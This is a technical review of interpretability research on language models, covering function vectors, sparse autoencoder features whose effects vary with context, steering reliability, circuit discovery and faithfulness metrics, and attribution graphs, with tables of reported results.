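*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a few attention heads carry a compact signal for a task, such as giving antonyms. The paper used causal mediation to find these heads. This method runs the model on few-shot prompts with scrambled examples, replaces one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. The outputs of the heads with the largest effects, averaged over a task's prompts and summed, form a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's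 activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

Adler and colleagues select heads by the size of their remainder on the task's prompts, which takes one run per prompt instead of a patched run for every head. They also injected the remainders in place of the heads' full outputs. The table gives the share of new questions that Gemma 2 2B then answered correctly.

| Task | Mediation heads, full outputs | Mediation heads, remainders | Deviation heads, full outputs | Deviation heads, remainders |
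|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The paper calls the two methods comparable. Their averages over the six tasks are close, 0.38 for mediation with full outputs and 0.39 for deviation with remainders, but on the capitals task one works and the other fails almost completely. Choosing heads by mediation and using their remainders gives the best average, 0.58, so subtracting the corpus average seems more useful for building the vector than for choosing the heads. In the larger GPT-J, the methods tied on all three tasks tested.

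Four of the heads that the deviation method selected for tasks in Gemma are among the model's fifteen most predictable heads on web text. Someone who studied them only on web text would have little reason to suspect that they carry tasks.

The form of the prompt also affects a function vector. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue from "salty". The antonym vector from English open-ended questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions made the beginnings of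 French words more likely, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

The team also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. In all four models, none of the top five such heads was among the top five by causal effect. Vectors built from these heads promoted "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever of the three formats they came from, but across the experiments they generally steered more weakly than function vectors whose format matched the prompt. Similarly, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that function vectors from written instructions and from examples share only a few of their top heads.

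*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides contrary evidence. In six models, function vectors worked about as well when they were extracted from prompts in one style and inserted into prompts in another as when the styles matched. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, average accuracy was 0.663 in both cases. The results probably disagree because switching between a natural and a symbolic template leaves the expected answer unchanged, while switching to French or multiple choice changes the answer's first token. A function vector encodes the task but also pushes the model toward that token.

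## Sparse autoencoder features whose effects change with the prompt

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model itself, whereas features come from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into feature activations z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then approximates the original vector as x̂ = Dz, and each column dⱼ of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. In the version that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use, training minimizes

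‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activation.

An active feature j contributes zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction, where the direction dⱼ is fixed and the strength zⱼ can change with context. As with any component, later layers may use the same contribution differently in different prompts, so a feature may not mean the same thing wherever it is active.

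### Removing one feature in many prompts

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much these effects differ. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes one active feature in many contexts and compares the resulting changes in the model's logits, the scores of all possible next tokens before the model converts them into probabilities. For feature j in context c, the effect is

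Δⱼ(c) = φ_c(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − φ_c(x̂).

Here φ_c inserts a vector into the model's run on prompt c, runs the remaining layers, and returns the logits. A negative entry means the feature had been raising that token's logit.

The baseline is the run with the full reconstruction x̂ rather than the original activation x, because reconstructions are imperfect. If a word's logit is 10 in the untouched model, 9 with the full reconstruction and 8.5 with the feature removed from the reconstruction, the feature's effect is −0.5. Comparing with the untouched model would give −1.5, most of which is reconstruction error. However, reconstruction error still slightly degrades the model in both runs.

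The team studied Gemma 2 2B about halfway through its layers, using three autoencoders with 65,536 features each. The ReLU autoencoder uses a penalty like the one above. The TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. The Matryoshka Batch TopK autoencoder applies that limit across a batch of tokens and nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

They also distinguished two roles, with names borrowed from programming. A value-like feature goes with a fixed piece of information, such as Paris. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies. Five tasks provided the features:

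- In RAVEL, the model recalls facts, such as which country a city is in. This is the value-like task.
- In Literal Sequence Copying, a random string of words appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- In Word Content, the prompt's examples assign a label to certain words, and the model must find those words among distractors and give the label.
- In PrOntoQA, the model applies rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".
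- In Token Translation, the model follows a translation format set by the prompt but takes the translated word from memory, so the team calls this task a hybrid.

For RAVEL, a search procedure selected the features needed to change a city's country without changing its other attributes. For the other four tasks, the team kept features that were active on at least 90% of all examples, and on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the prompt families. This left between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder, none of which was in the corresponding RAVEL set. Several features were kept for more than one task. With TopK, for instance, the features for copying and for Word Content overlapped by 40%.

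The model's accuracy depends on these few features. Ablating nine TopK features together cut accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. In all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls, although the drop was only 4.3 percentage points for copying with the ReLU autoencoder.

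To classify a feature's effects, the method scales each Δ to length 1, so that only its direction v counts, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = (1 / n(n − 1)) Σ vᵢ · vₖ, summed over all i ≠ k.

A feature has one stable direction if C is at least 0.8. If C is lower, the method checks whether the feature's effects point both ways along a single axis, form a few tight clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions. The w × c unit would fit the single-axis category because its effect changes sign with an instruction. The table combines results from the three autoencoders for the four prompt-based tasks and leaves out the 45% of RAVEL features that had too few usable contexts.

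| Effects across contexts | Four prompt-based tasks | RAVEL, ReLU | RAVEL, TopK | RAVEL, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features classified | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One stable direction | 3 (1.3%) | 5 (0.1%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Both ways along one axis | 0 | 12 (0.2%) | 0 | 2 (0.1%) |
| A few separate directions | 0 | 0 | 11 (0.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 424 (36.3%) | 530 (30.3%) |
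| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 1,860 (24.1%) | 277 (23.7%) | 452 (25.8%) |
| Fits no category | 159 (66.5%) | 4,760 (61.7%) | 441 (37.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

Almost no value-like or pointer-like feature has one stable direction. The effects of value-like features, however, often stay within a few dimensions, unlike those of pointer-like features. For example, removing a "France" feature might raise the model's scores for rival countries in one sentence and for rival languages in another. Clean reversals of sign are very rare, occurring in 14 of more than 10,000 value-like features and in none of the pointer-like ones.

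Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as predominantly diffuse, which is true of 74 of the 80 features that fit some category, but two thirds of the features fit none. The uncategorized features also failed the test for a single direction, but the test is strict, and a feature with an average similarity of 0.7 would fail it even though its effects have a good deal in common across prompts. The comparison also weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including thousands that the model would never output at that point. The two groups differ in how the team selected them as well as in their role, so selection may account for part of the gap.

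### A constant job without a constant effect

One copying prompt contains the words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five, so the correct next word is "enlarged". Suppose the correct next word in a second prompt of the same kind is "apple", and a feature supports copying equally well in both prompts. In each, removing the feature lowers the logit of the correct word by 2 and raises the logit of "the", a common fallback, by 1.

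The changes for "enlarged", "apple" and "the", in that order, are (−2, 0, +1) in the first prompt and (0, −2, +1) in the second. The dot product is 1 and each vector has length √5, so the cosine similarity is 1/5, or 0.2. If every prompt has a different answer, C stays at 0.2 however many prompts the researcher adds, and the feature is far from having one stable direction.

Averaging across prompts makes the feature even harder to interpret. Over fifty prompts with fifty different answers, the mean logit change is −0.04 for each answer and +1 for "the". A researcher who looked at the mean would conclude that the feature mainly suppresses "the". One who measured only the correct answer's logit on each prompt would find a change of −2 every time.

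The feature in this example consistently raises the probability of whichever word came next the first time. That word depends on the prompt, so a fixed list of words can't describe the feature's effect. The function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues extracted had a related problem, since they encoded a task but also pushed the model toward one format's first token.

Real features may have less tidy effects. Hoang and colleagues measured effects only at the output, and they point out that a feature with diffuse effects there could still have a simple effect a layer or two after the autoencoder. Repeating the measurement at successive layers would show where the effects spread out.

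### Steering that works on some inputs

Steering usually adds the same vector on every prompt, so it should be unreliable wherever effects depend on context. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama 2 and Qwen chat models and found that the results varied widely between inputs. On a significant portion of inputs, steering produced the opposite of the intended change. Part of the variation came from the models' preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Adding instructions for or against the behavior to the system prompt or the user's message consistently made steering weaker. Behaviors that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other, which suggested that the cause lay more in the data than in the model.

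Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for that cause in 36 of the same datasets, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each dataset contains questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a certain behavior. An example is whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The steering vector s is the average difference between the activations for the two answers,

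s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior and y⁻ the one that doesn't.

Two measurements on the activations predicted how reliably a behavior could be steered: how closely the individual differences align with s, and how well the activations for the two answers separate when projected onto s.

The first has a simple geometric meaning. If many difference vectors have equal length and an average pairwise cosine of C, their average cosine with their mean, the steering vector, is about √C. At C = 0.8, a typical difference vector has a cosine of about 0.9 with the steering vector. At C = 0.2, the cosine is about 0.45, an angle of more than 60 degrees, so the steering vector poorly summarizes almost every example used to compute it.

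Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. If steering works badly for a behavior, rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to fix it. Braun attributes these failures to behaviors that don't correspond to a single line in activation space. Both measurements take little computation because they need only the activations used to build the vector. However, they rate a whole dataset and don't identify the individual inputs on which steering will have the opposite of its intended effect.

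### Treating every token separately

The training objective contains an assumption about context too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that it adds up an error and a penalty for each token, with no term linking one token to another. In Bayesian terms, minimizing such a sum means looking for the most probable feature activations under the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π exp(−λR(z_t)),

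where R is the sparsity penalty and the product runs over the T tokens. A product of identical factors means that the tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. The features active on one word carry no information about those active on the next, and the number of active features should be about the same at the start of a document as at the end.

In two language models, the intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, grew steadily with position in the text. The correlation between a token's activation and earlier ones also changed with position. Up to 80% of the variance in an activation lay within the space spanned by the activations of the previous 500 tokens. Any 500 vectors would capture some of this variance by chance, but the real activations were much more structured than an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant.

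A prior is only a preference, so ordinary autoencoders can still learn a feature that stays active throughout a French text. The limit on the number of active features causes a more serious problem. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of dimensions in which activations vary equals or exceeds this limit, an accurate autoencoder must represent some nearly identical activations with different sets of features. The number of dimensions grows with position, so the problem should get worse later in a document. A label based on short passages could then fail in long ones because the autoencoder has switched to other features, even though the model still represents the concept in the same way.

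Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts, x_t = x_p,t + x_n,t. An attention layer computes the predictable part, x_p,t, from the preceding activations. A standard sparse autoencoder then represents the novel part, x_n,t, which is what the preceding activations don't predict. Only the novel part has to be sparse. Lubana and colleagues call the method Temporal SAE in the version they presented at ICLR 2026.

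On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders, and the predictable part made up roughly 80% of the reconstruction by vector length. That part followed the text's larger structure. In 50 synthetic stories, its codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while the codes of ordinary autoencoders showed little similarity either way. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though the training data came from a version of the model without chat training. It also handled sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, whereas clusters of ordinary features suggested the misleading reading.

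The evidence that the model uses this structure is weaker. In one test, the prompt was a random walk through a small network of words, and the researchers replaced the code for the current word with the code for another. Swapping the predictable part changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of nine words. Swapping any of the other codes did not work at all. The method was also less successful in a late layer of Llama, where the novel part dominated. It mainly helps someone labeling features to separate what the surrounding text contributed from what the current word added. The novel part still consists of ordinary features, and the method does not make their effects on the output more constant.

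### Inputs unlike the training data

An autoencoder learns its dictionary from a particular body of text, and the dictionary may not fit other text. Suresh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2, letter by letter, on simple children's stories that contained no typos. They trained autoencoders on the same stories and then added typos to new stories. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features became active at one of the middle layers, and reconstruction error increased.

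They combined the two signs into one score,

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where s is the median error on the training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i activates. Surprising features count for more. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its activation. With typos in half the words, the mean score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of them, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text, so a mild shift would be hard to detect from a single passage.

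The paper interprets the additional features as spurious concepts that the model infers from the damaged text. They could also come from the autoencoder, which had not been trained on typos and had no features for them, so it may have approximated an unfamiliar activation using the closest features it had. Typos do affect the model itself. When 5% of the words in each question contained typos, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a standard knowledge test fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. More features also became active, but this doesn't establish that they caused the errors. Under either explanation, the features' usual labels are a poor guide to what they are doing on text with typos.

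Detectors can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested this on artificial activations generated from known concepts, with certain pairs of concepts withheld from training. A detector can succeed in training by tracking a different concept that usually appears with its target, much as an "honesty" feature might track formality, and then fail on the withheld pairs. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better on those pairs than classifiers that used the raw activations.

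To find out why, the researchers replaced the encoder, which computes features in one fixed step, with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input. This search led to about 97% accuracy on the withheld pairs when it used the true dictionary, even with 10,000 concepts. It hardly helped when it used the autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. An older dictionary-learning algorithm did well with up to 500 concepts but also failed with larger numbers of them.

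It is still unclear whether this happens with real text. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the older algorithm's features gave an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for autoencoder features and 95.6% for raw activations. Those tests did not withhold any combinations, and no public benchmark for language models does.

### Describing features from the weights

Most feature labels are based on top-activating examples, so they depend on the text those examples came from. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes features without using any text. Comparing a feature's encoder weights with the model's input vector for each token shows which tokens tend to activate the feature. Passing its decoder direction through the model's output weights shows which tokens it promotes, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" for one feature in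 Gemma 2 9B. Passing the same direction through the next layer's attention weights shows whether the feature affects which positions a head attends to or how much attention the feature's own position receives.

Only some features can be described clearly in terms of tokens. Liu and Deng required a feature's top ten tokens to be similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and its influence to be concentrated on few tokens. When features were judged by the tokens they promote, about a quarter qualified in the two Gemma models, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These figures depend on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same when they changed the cutoffs.

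Ablation supported the descriptions. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a qualifying feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without a clear description. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for qualifying features and at most 0.13 for the comparison features. Features chosen for their role in attention also affected attention much more than their counterparts did.

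However, these checks tested each feature on only one prompt, the one that activated it most strongly. The description doesn't depend on a dataset, but the evidence for it comes from the context where the feature is most likely to behave as described. The output test also measured only the size of the change, so a change in the wrong direction would have counted as a success.

We can calculate a feature's direct effect on the output, and its effect on attention in the next layer, from the weights. Its other effects depend on the prompt, and for a feature in the middle of the model they can be most of the total. A copying feature would probably fail the token test because it doesn't promote the same word every time. Its attention weights might show that it helps a head find the earlier passage, but not which word the head copies, because that word comes from the prompt.

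## Circuits that explain one wording of a task and not another

Researchers usually name a circuit after a task, such as addition, which suggests that the model handles every example of the task in the same way. They can't check this with the usual method of finding circuits, because it averages over all the examples before selecting parts of the model.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

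The method treats the model as a graph. Each node is an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. By this count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the common procedure for finding circuits and test its assumptions. Researchers write several hundred prompts for a task and pair each with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the cue needed to answer correctly. In indirect object identification, for example, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt replaces the second "John" with a random name, so the answer could be either Mary or John.

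For each prompt x, every edge e gets a score s(e; x), which is the change in the output when the edge carries its counterfactual value instead of its real one. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for each edge. Most researchers therefore estimate all the scores at once from gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each edge's value. Rai and colleagues mainly use a version called EAP-IG, which averages the gradients at several points between the counterfactual prompt and the real one. The next step averages each edge's score over the n prompts,

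s(e) = (1/n) Σ s(e; xᵢ),

and keeps the edges with the highest averages, in this case the top 5%.

To test the resulting circuit C, the researchers run the model with all other edges carrying counterfactual values. Its faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated, including the circuit.

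Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −1 for the ablated model. A circuit with m = 3 then has a faithfulness of 0.8. A circuit with m = 5 scores 1.2, which happens when the omitted edges worked, on balance, against the right answer. A circuit with m = −2 scores −0.2 because it favors the wrong answer even more than the ablated model does. When m is nearly the same for the full and ablated models, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the circuit's output changes the score a lot. Of the 817 scores that Rai and colleagues report for variants of their tasks, 125 are outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49.

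### One circuit for two tasks

To test what averaging does when the examples rely on different mechanisms, the team mixed two tasks. One was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model reads, for example, that box D holds a medicine and box C a rose, and must then complete "Box D contains the". They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using addition prompts alone, entity-binding prompts alone, and an equal mixture of the two.

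| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it contains more than one mechanism. Of these edges, 28% appear in both specialized circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who mistook the mixture of tasks for a single task could easily report a single mechanism, because the mixed circuit scores well on both.

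Circuits that EAP-IG found on a mix of prompts from two tasks remained usable on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. The two tasks don't need equal shares of the prompts. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found only on sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names, scored −0.47 on indirect object identification. Once 30% of the prompts came from indirect object identification, the circuit reached 88% of the score of the circuit found on that task alone.

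The result depends partly on the method. EAP, a cruder gradient estimate, gave the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. But when addition was mixed with entity binding, its circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured addition. Averaging can therefore merge two mechanisms or lose most of one. A faithfulness score over the whole dataset wouldn't reveal a merger, and could hide a loss if few examples used the lost mechanism.

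### Different wordings of one task

A dataset for one task might contain a mixture similar to that of addition and boxes, but harder to notice. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the word order, the phrasing of a sum, or the labels (for instance, "Person X" instead of a name). They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 prompts from each comparable variant.

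A circuit fails to transfer if it scores worse on the new variant than that variant's own circuit does and the gap exceeds an allowance for noise. The team estimated this allowance by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and recording how much two scores for the same circuit could differ. The median allowance was 0.056.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
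| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion transfer in every case, in all three models tested, so a change of form doesn't always require a new circuit.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence that a model handles two versions of a task differently. In all three models, circuits for indirect object identification failed in both directions between ordinary names and labels like "Person X". In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit found on labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Some of the seven pairs failed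 only narrowly. In one entity-binding pair, a circuit scored 0.92 on a variant whose own circuit scored 0.98, a gap just larger than the allowance.

The position of the answer made some of the largest differences. In one set of prompts, Qwen2.5 7B read a list of eight objects in boxes and had to name the object in one of them. The circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on questions about the eighth scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results give 0.80.) One likely cause is that standard methods assume an edge matters equally at every position in the prompt, although different positions often need different computations. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) identifies this problem and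 proposes a method that takes position into account when scoring edges.

The circuits' edges are weaker evidence than their scores. The median overlap (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either circuit) was 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for two-way pairs. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, and random sets of edges by 0.026. So apart from the seven clearest pairs, circuits for different variants typically overlap almost as much as circuits for the same variant.

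### Why one-way transfer is hard to read

The circuit for the eighth object scored 1.22 on questions about the first, so that pair counts as transferring one way. Two explanations predict the same pair of scores. The model may answer questions about the eighth object using everything it uses for the first, plus something more. Or it may use two different mechanisms that share some edges, and the top 5% of edges for the eighth object may include enough of the first object's mechanism for that circuit to work on both.

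The test adds to the ambiguity because a circuit can fail it only by scoring too low. The score of 1.22 is about as far above the full model's score of 1 as the first object's own circuit, at 0.80, is below it. A circuit found on lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost double the full model's effect, which also counts as successful transfer.

The noise allowance can also make trivial differences count. No circuit scored more than about 0.03 below the target variant's own circuit, yet two of the five pairs still count as one-way because the scores varied so little. The allowance reflects only the choice of test prompts, but different discovery prompts would have produced a somewhat different circuit, as the overlap of 0.58 shows.

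Difficulty may also matter. Qwen2.5 correctly answers about 68% of questions about lists of two boxes, compared with about 98% when it has to find one of the later objects in a list of eight. Rai and colleagues warn that when a model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop in faithfulness may reflect difficulty rather than a different mechanism. The 86 one-way pairs are good evidence that a circuit's score depends on how the researcher words the task, but much weaker evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for each wording.

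### Grouping the examples before averaging

If averaging merges the mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the examples first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. They score the edges on each prompt separately and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then compress each set to 20 numbers and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm. Finally, they use the usual procedure to find one circuit per group.

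The algorithm sorted mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained prompts from only one task, although it had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits from sequence-completion groups did well on sequence completion and scored near zero on almost all of the other task's prompts. The circuits from the other task's groups showed the reverse. When the team divided the prompts at random, each circuit worked about equally well on both tasks.

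The method is less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs that had failed both ways, it mostly placed the two variants in different groups. But the groups' circuits showed a clear division of labor in only four pairs and a weaker one in another pair, while random groups showed a division of labor in two pairs. For the other pairs, grouping did not consistently beat chance. The team also had to supply the number of groups, because the automatic rule typically gave about ten when there were only two or three variants.

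Even a perfect separation doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ. In Llama 3.1, the algorithm completely separated sums of two numbers from sums of three. Yet on each kind of sum, the two groups' circuits got the same score to two decimal places. The algorithm can evidently group prompts by differences that don't affect which circuit works. The paper therefore treats each group as a hypothesis, which researchers still have to test by running each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts. It also leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which is necessary for using the circuits on new inputs.

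### One circuit for one question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the edges that lead a model to its answer to one particular question, rather than averaging over many prompts.

Edge scores are noisier without averaging. An edge that carries irrelevant information can score high on one prompt by chance, but such errors mostly cancel over hundreds of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, a 1,000-edge circuit for the whole indirect-object dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits of the same size for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average. Averaging also removes real differences between examples, so studying those differences requires another way to deal with the noise.

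The faithfulness score also becomes erratic on single questions. Wu and Barez replaced it with

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1),

which equals 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1). It always lies between 0 and 1 and penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. They compared the two scores on multiple-choice questions about marketing, using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Here m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

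| Question | Full model | Model on corrupted question | Circuit | Faithfulness f | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the second question, the model did better after the researchers corrupted the prompt. This made the denominator of f negative, and the circuit scored above 1 even though it did worse than the full model. By the new measure, the circuit that scored 1.98 on lists of two boxes would get 0.02 and would no longer count as transferring.

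Wu and Barez also noticed that a search on one prompt could fail to find a faithful circuit, while a search on a paraphrase found one that worked on the original. This led them to best-of-N sampling, which tries several candidates. On MMLU, a standard knowledge test, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges recovered an average of about 60% of its performance on a question. On MMLU's astronomy questions, the ordinary method had needed about 26% of the edges just to beat a random selection.

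The paraphrase result should be weighed against the failures that Rai and colleagues found. If a circuit found on one wording works on another, the model probably uses many of the same components for both, and the search on the original wording may have failed only because its scores were noisy. Noise could also explain some of the apparent differences between variants, although averaging over 600 prompts should make it much less of a problem.

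*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also works prompt by prompt. Its method traces the signals that make one token attend to another and needs only one run of the model.

### What an attribution graph holds fixed

Attribution graphs also explain one prompt at a time, but in terms of features rather than whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced them. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates the output of the model's feed-forward layers. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

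Replacing the feed-forward layers with this imitation gives a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a fixed term that corrects the imitation's errors. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each other position) and the normalization denominators (the numbers the model uses to rescale its vectors between layers). With these changes, the copy matches the model's output exactly on that prompt.

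With these quantities fixed, the influence of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the direct paths between the two. The input to any feature is the sum of the arrows that lead to it. The researchers can then discard weak arrows and read the graph as a series of steps. For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to "DAG".

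The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing the model's attention, which the method does not explain. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to one word because of a feature elsewhere in the sentence. The graph includes the information that the head moved, but not the feature that directed its attention to that word. If someone changed that feature, the real model might attend to another word, while the frozen copy would still give 70% of its attention to the original one.

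An exact match on one prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the copy would respond to changes as the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to an approximation of a curve near a single point. To test their graphs, they changed features in the real model and checked whether the effects agreed with the arrows. The effects generally agreed in direction, if not in size, with some exceptions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the graphs to models that take images as input, and still freezes attention and normalization.

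### Tracing why the model attended

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added much of the missing part. Before the model converts attention scores into shares, a head's score for a pair of positions is x_qᵀWx_k, where x_q and x_k are the vectors at the two positions and W is fixed by the head's weights. The researchers write each vector as a sum of features and multiply out the product. Each resulting term,

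aᵢbⱼ(fᵢᵀWfⱼ),

shows how much one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position together raise or lower the score.

They applied this to the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model had copied the name but not how it had selected that word. The new terms suggest that the responsible heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads for this effect, perhaps because other heads compensate when only a few change.

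The terms explain a position's attention score, but the share of attention it receives also depends on the scores of other positions. Researchers still have to look by hand for features that steer the head's attention away from other words. Kamath and colleagues also expect their labels for heads to hold only on the prompt they studied, since heads often have different functions in different texts. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for a small number of interpretable parts in the space where a head compares positions, instead of listing pairs of features.

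Labeling the features in a single-prompt graph usually requires testing them on other prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was most active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Based on this sentence alone, it could have been a detector for "is". On five related sentences, it was most active on various small words, including "the" and "as", and especially just before "capital", so it is better labeled as promoting the word "capital".

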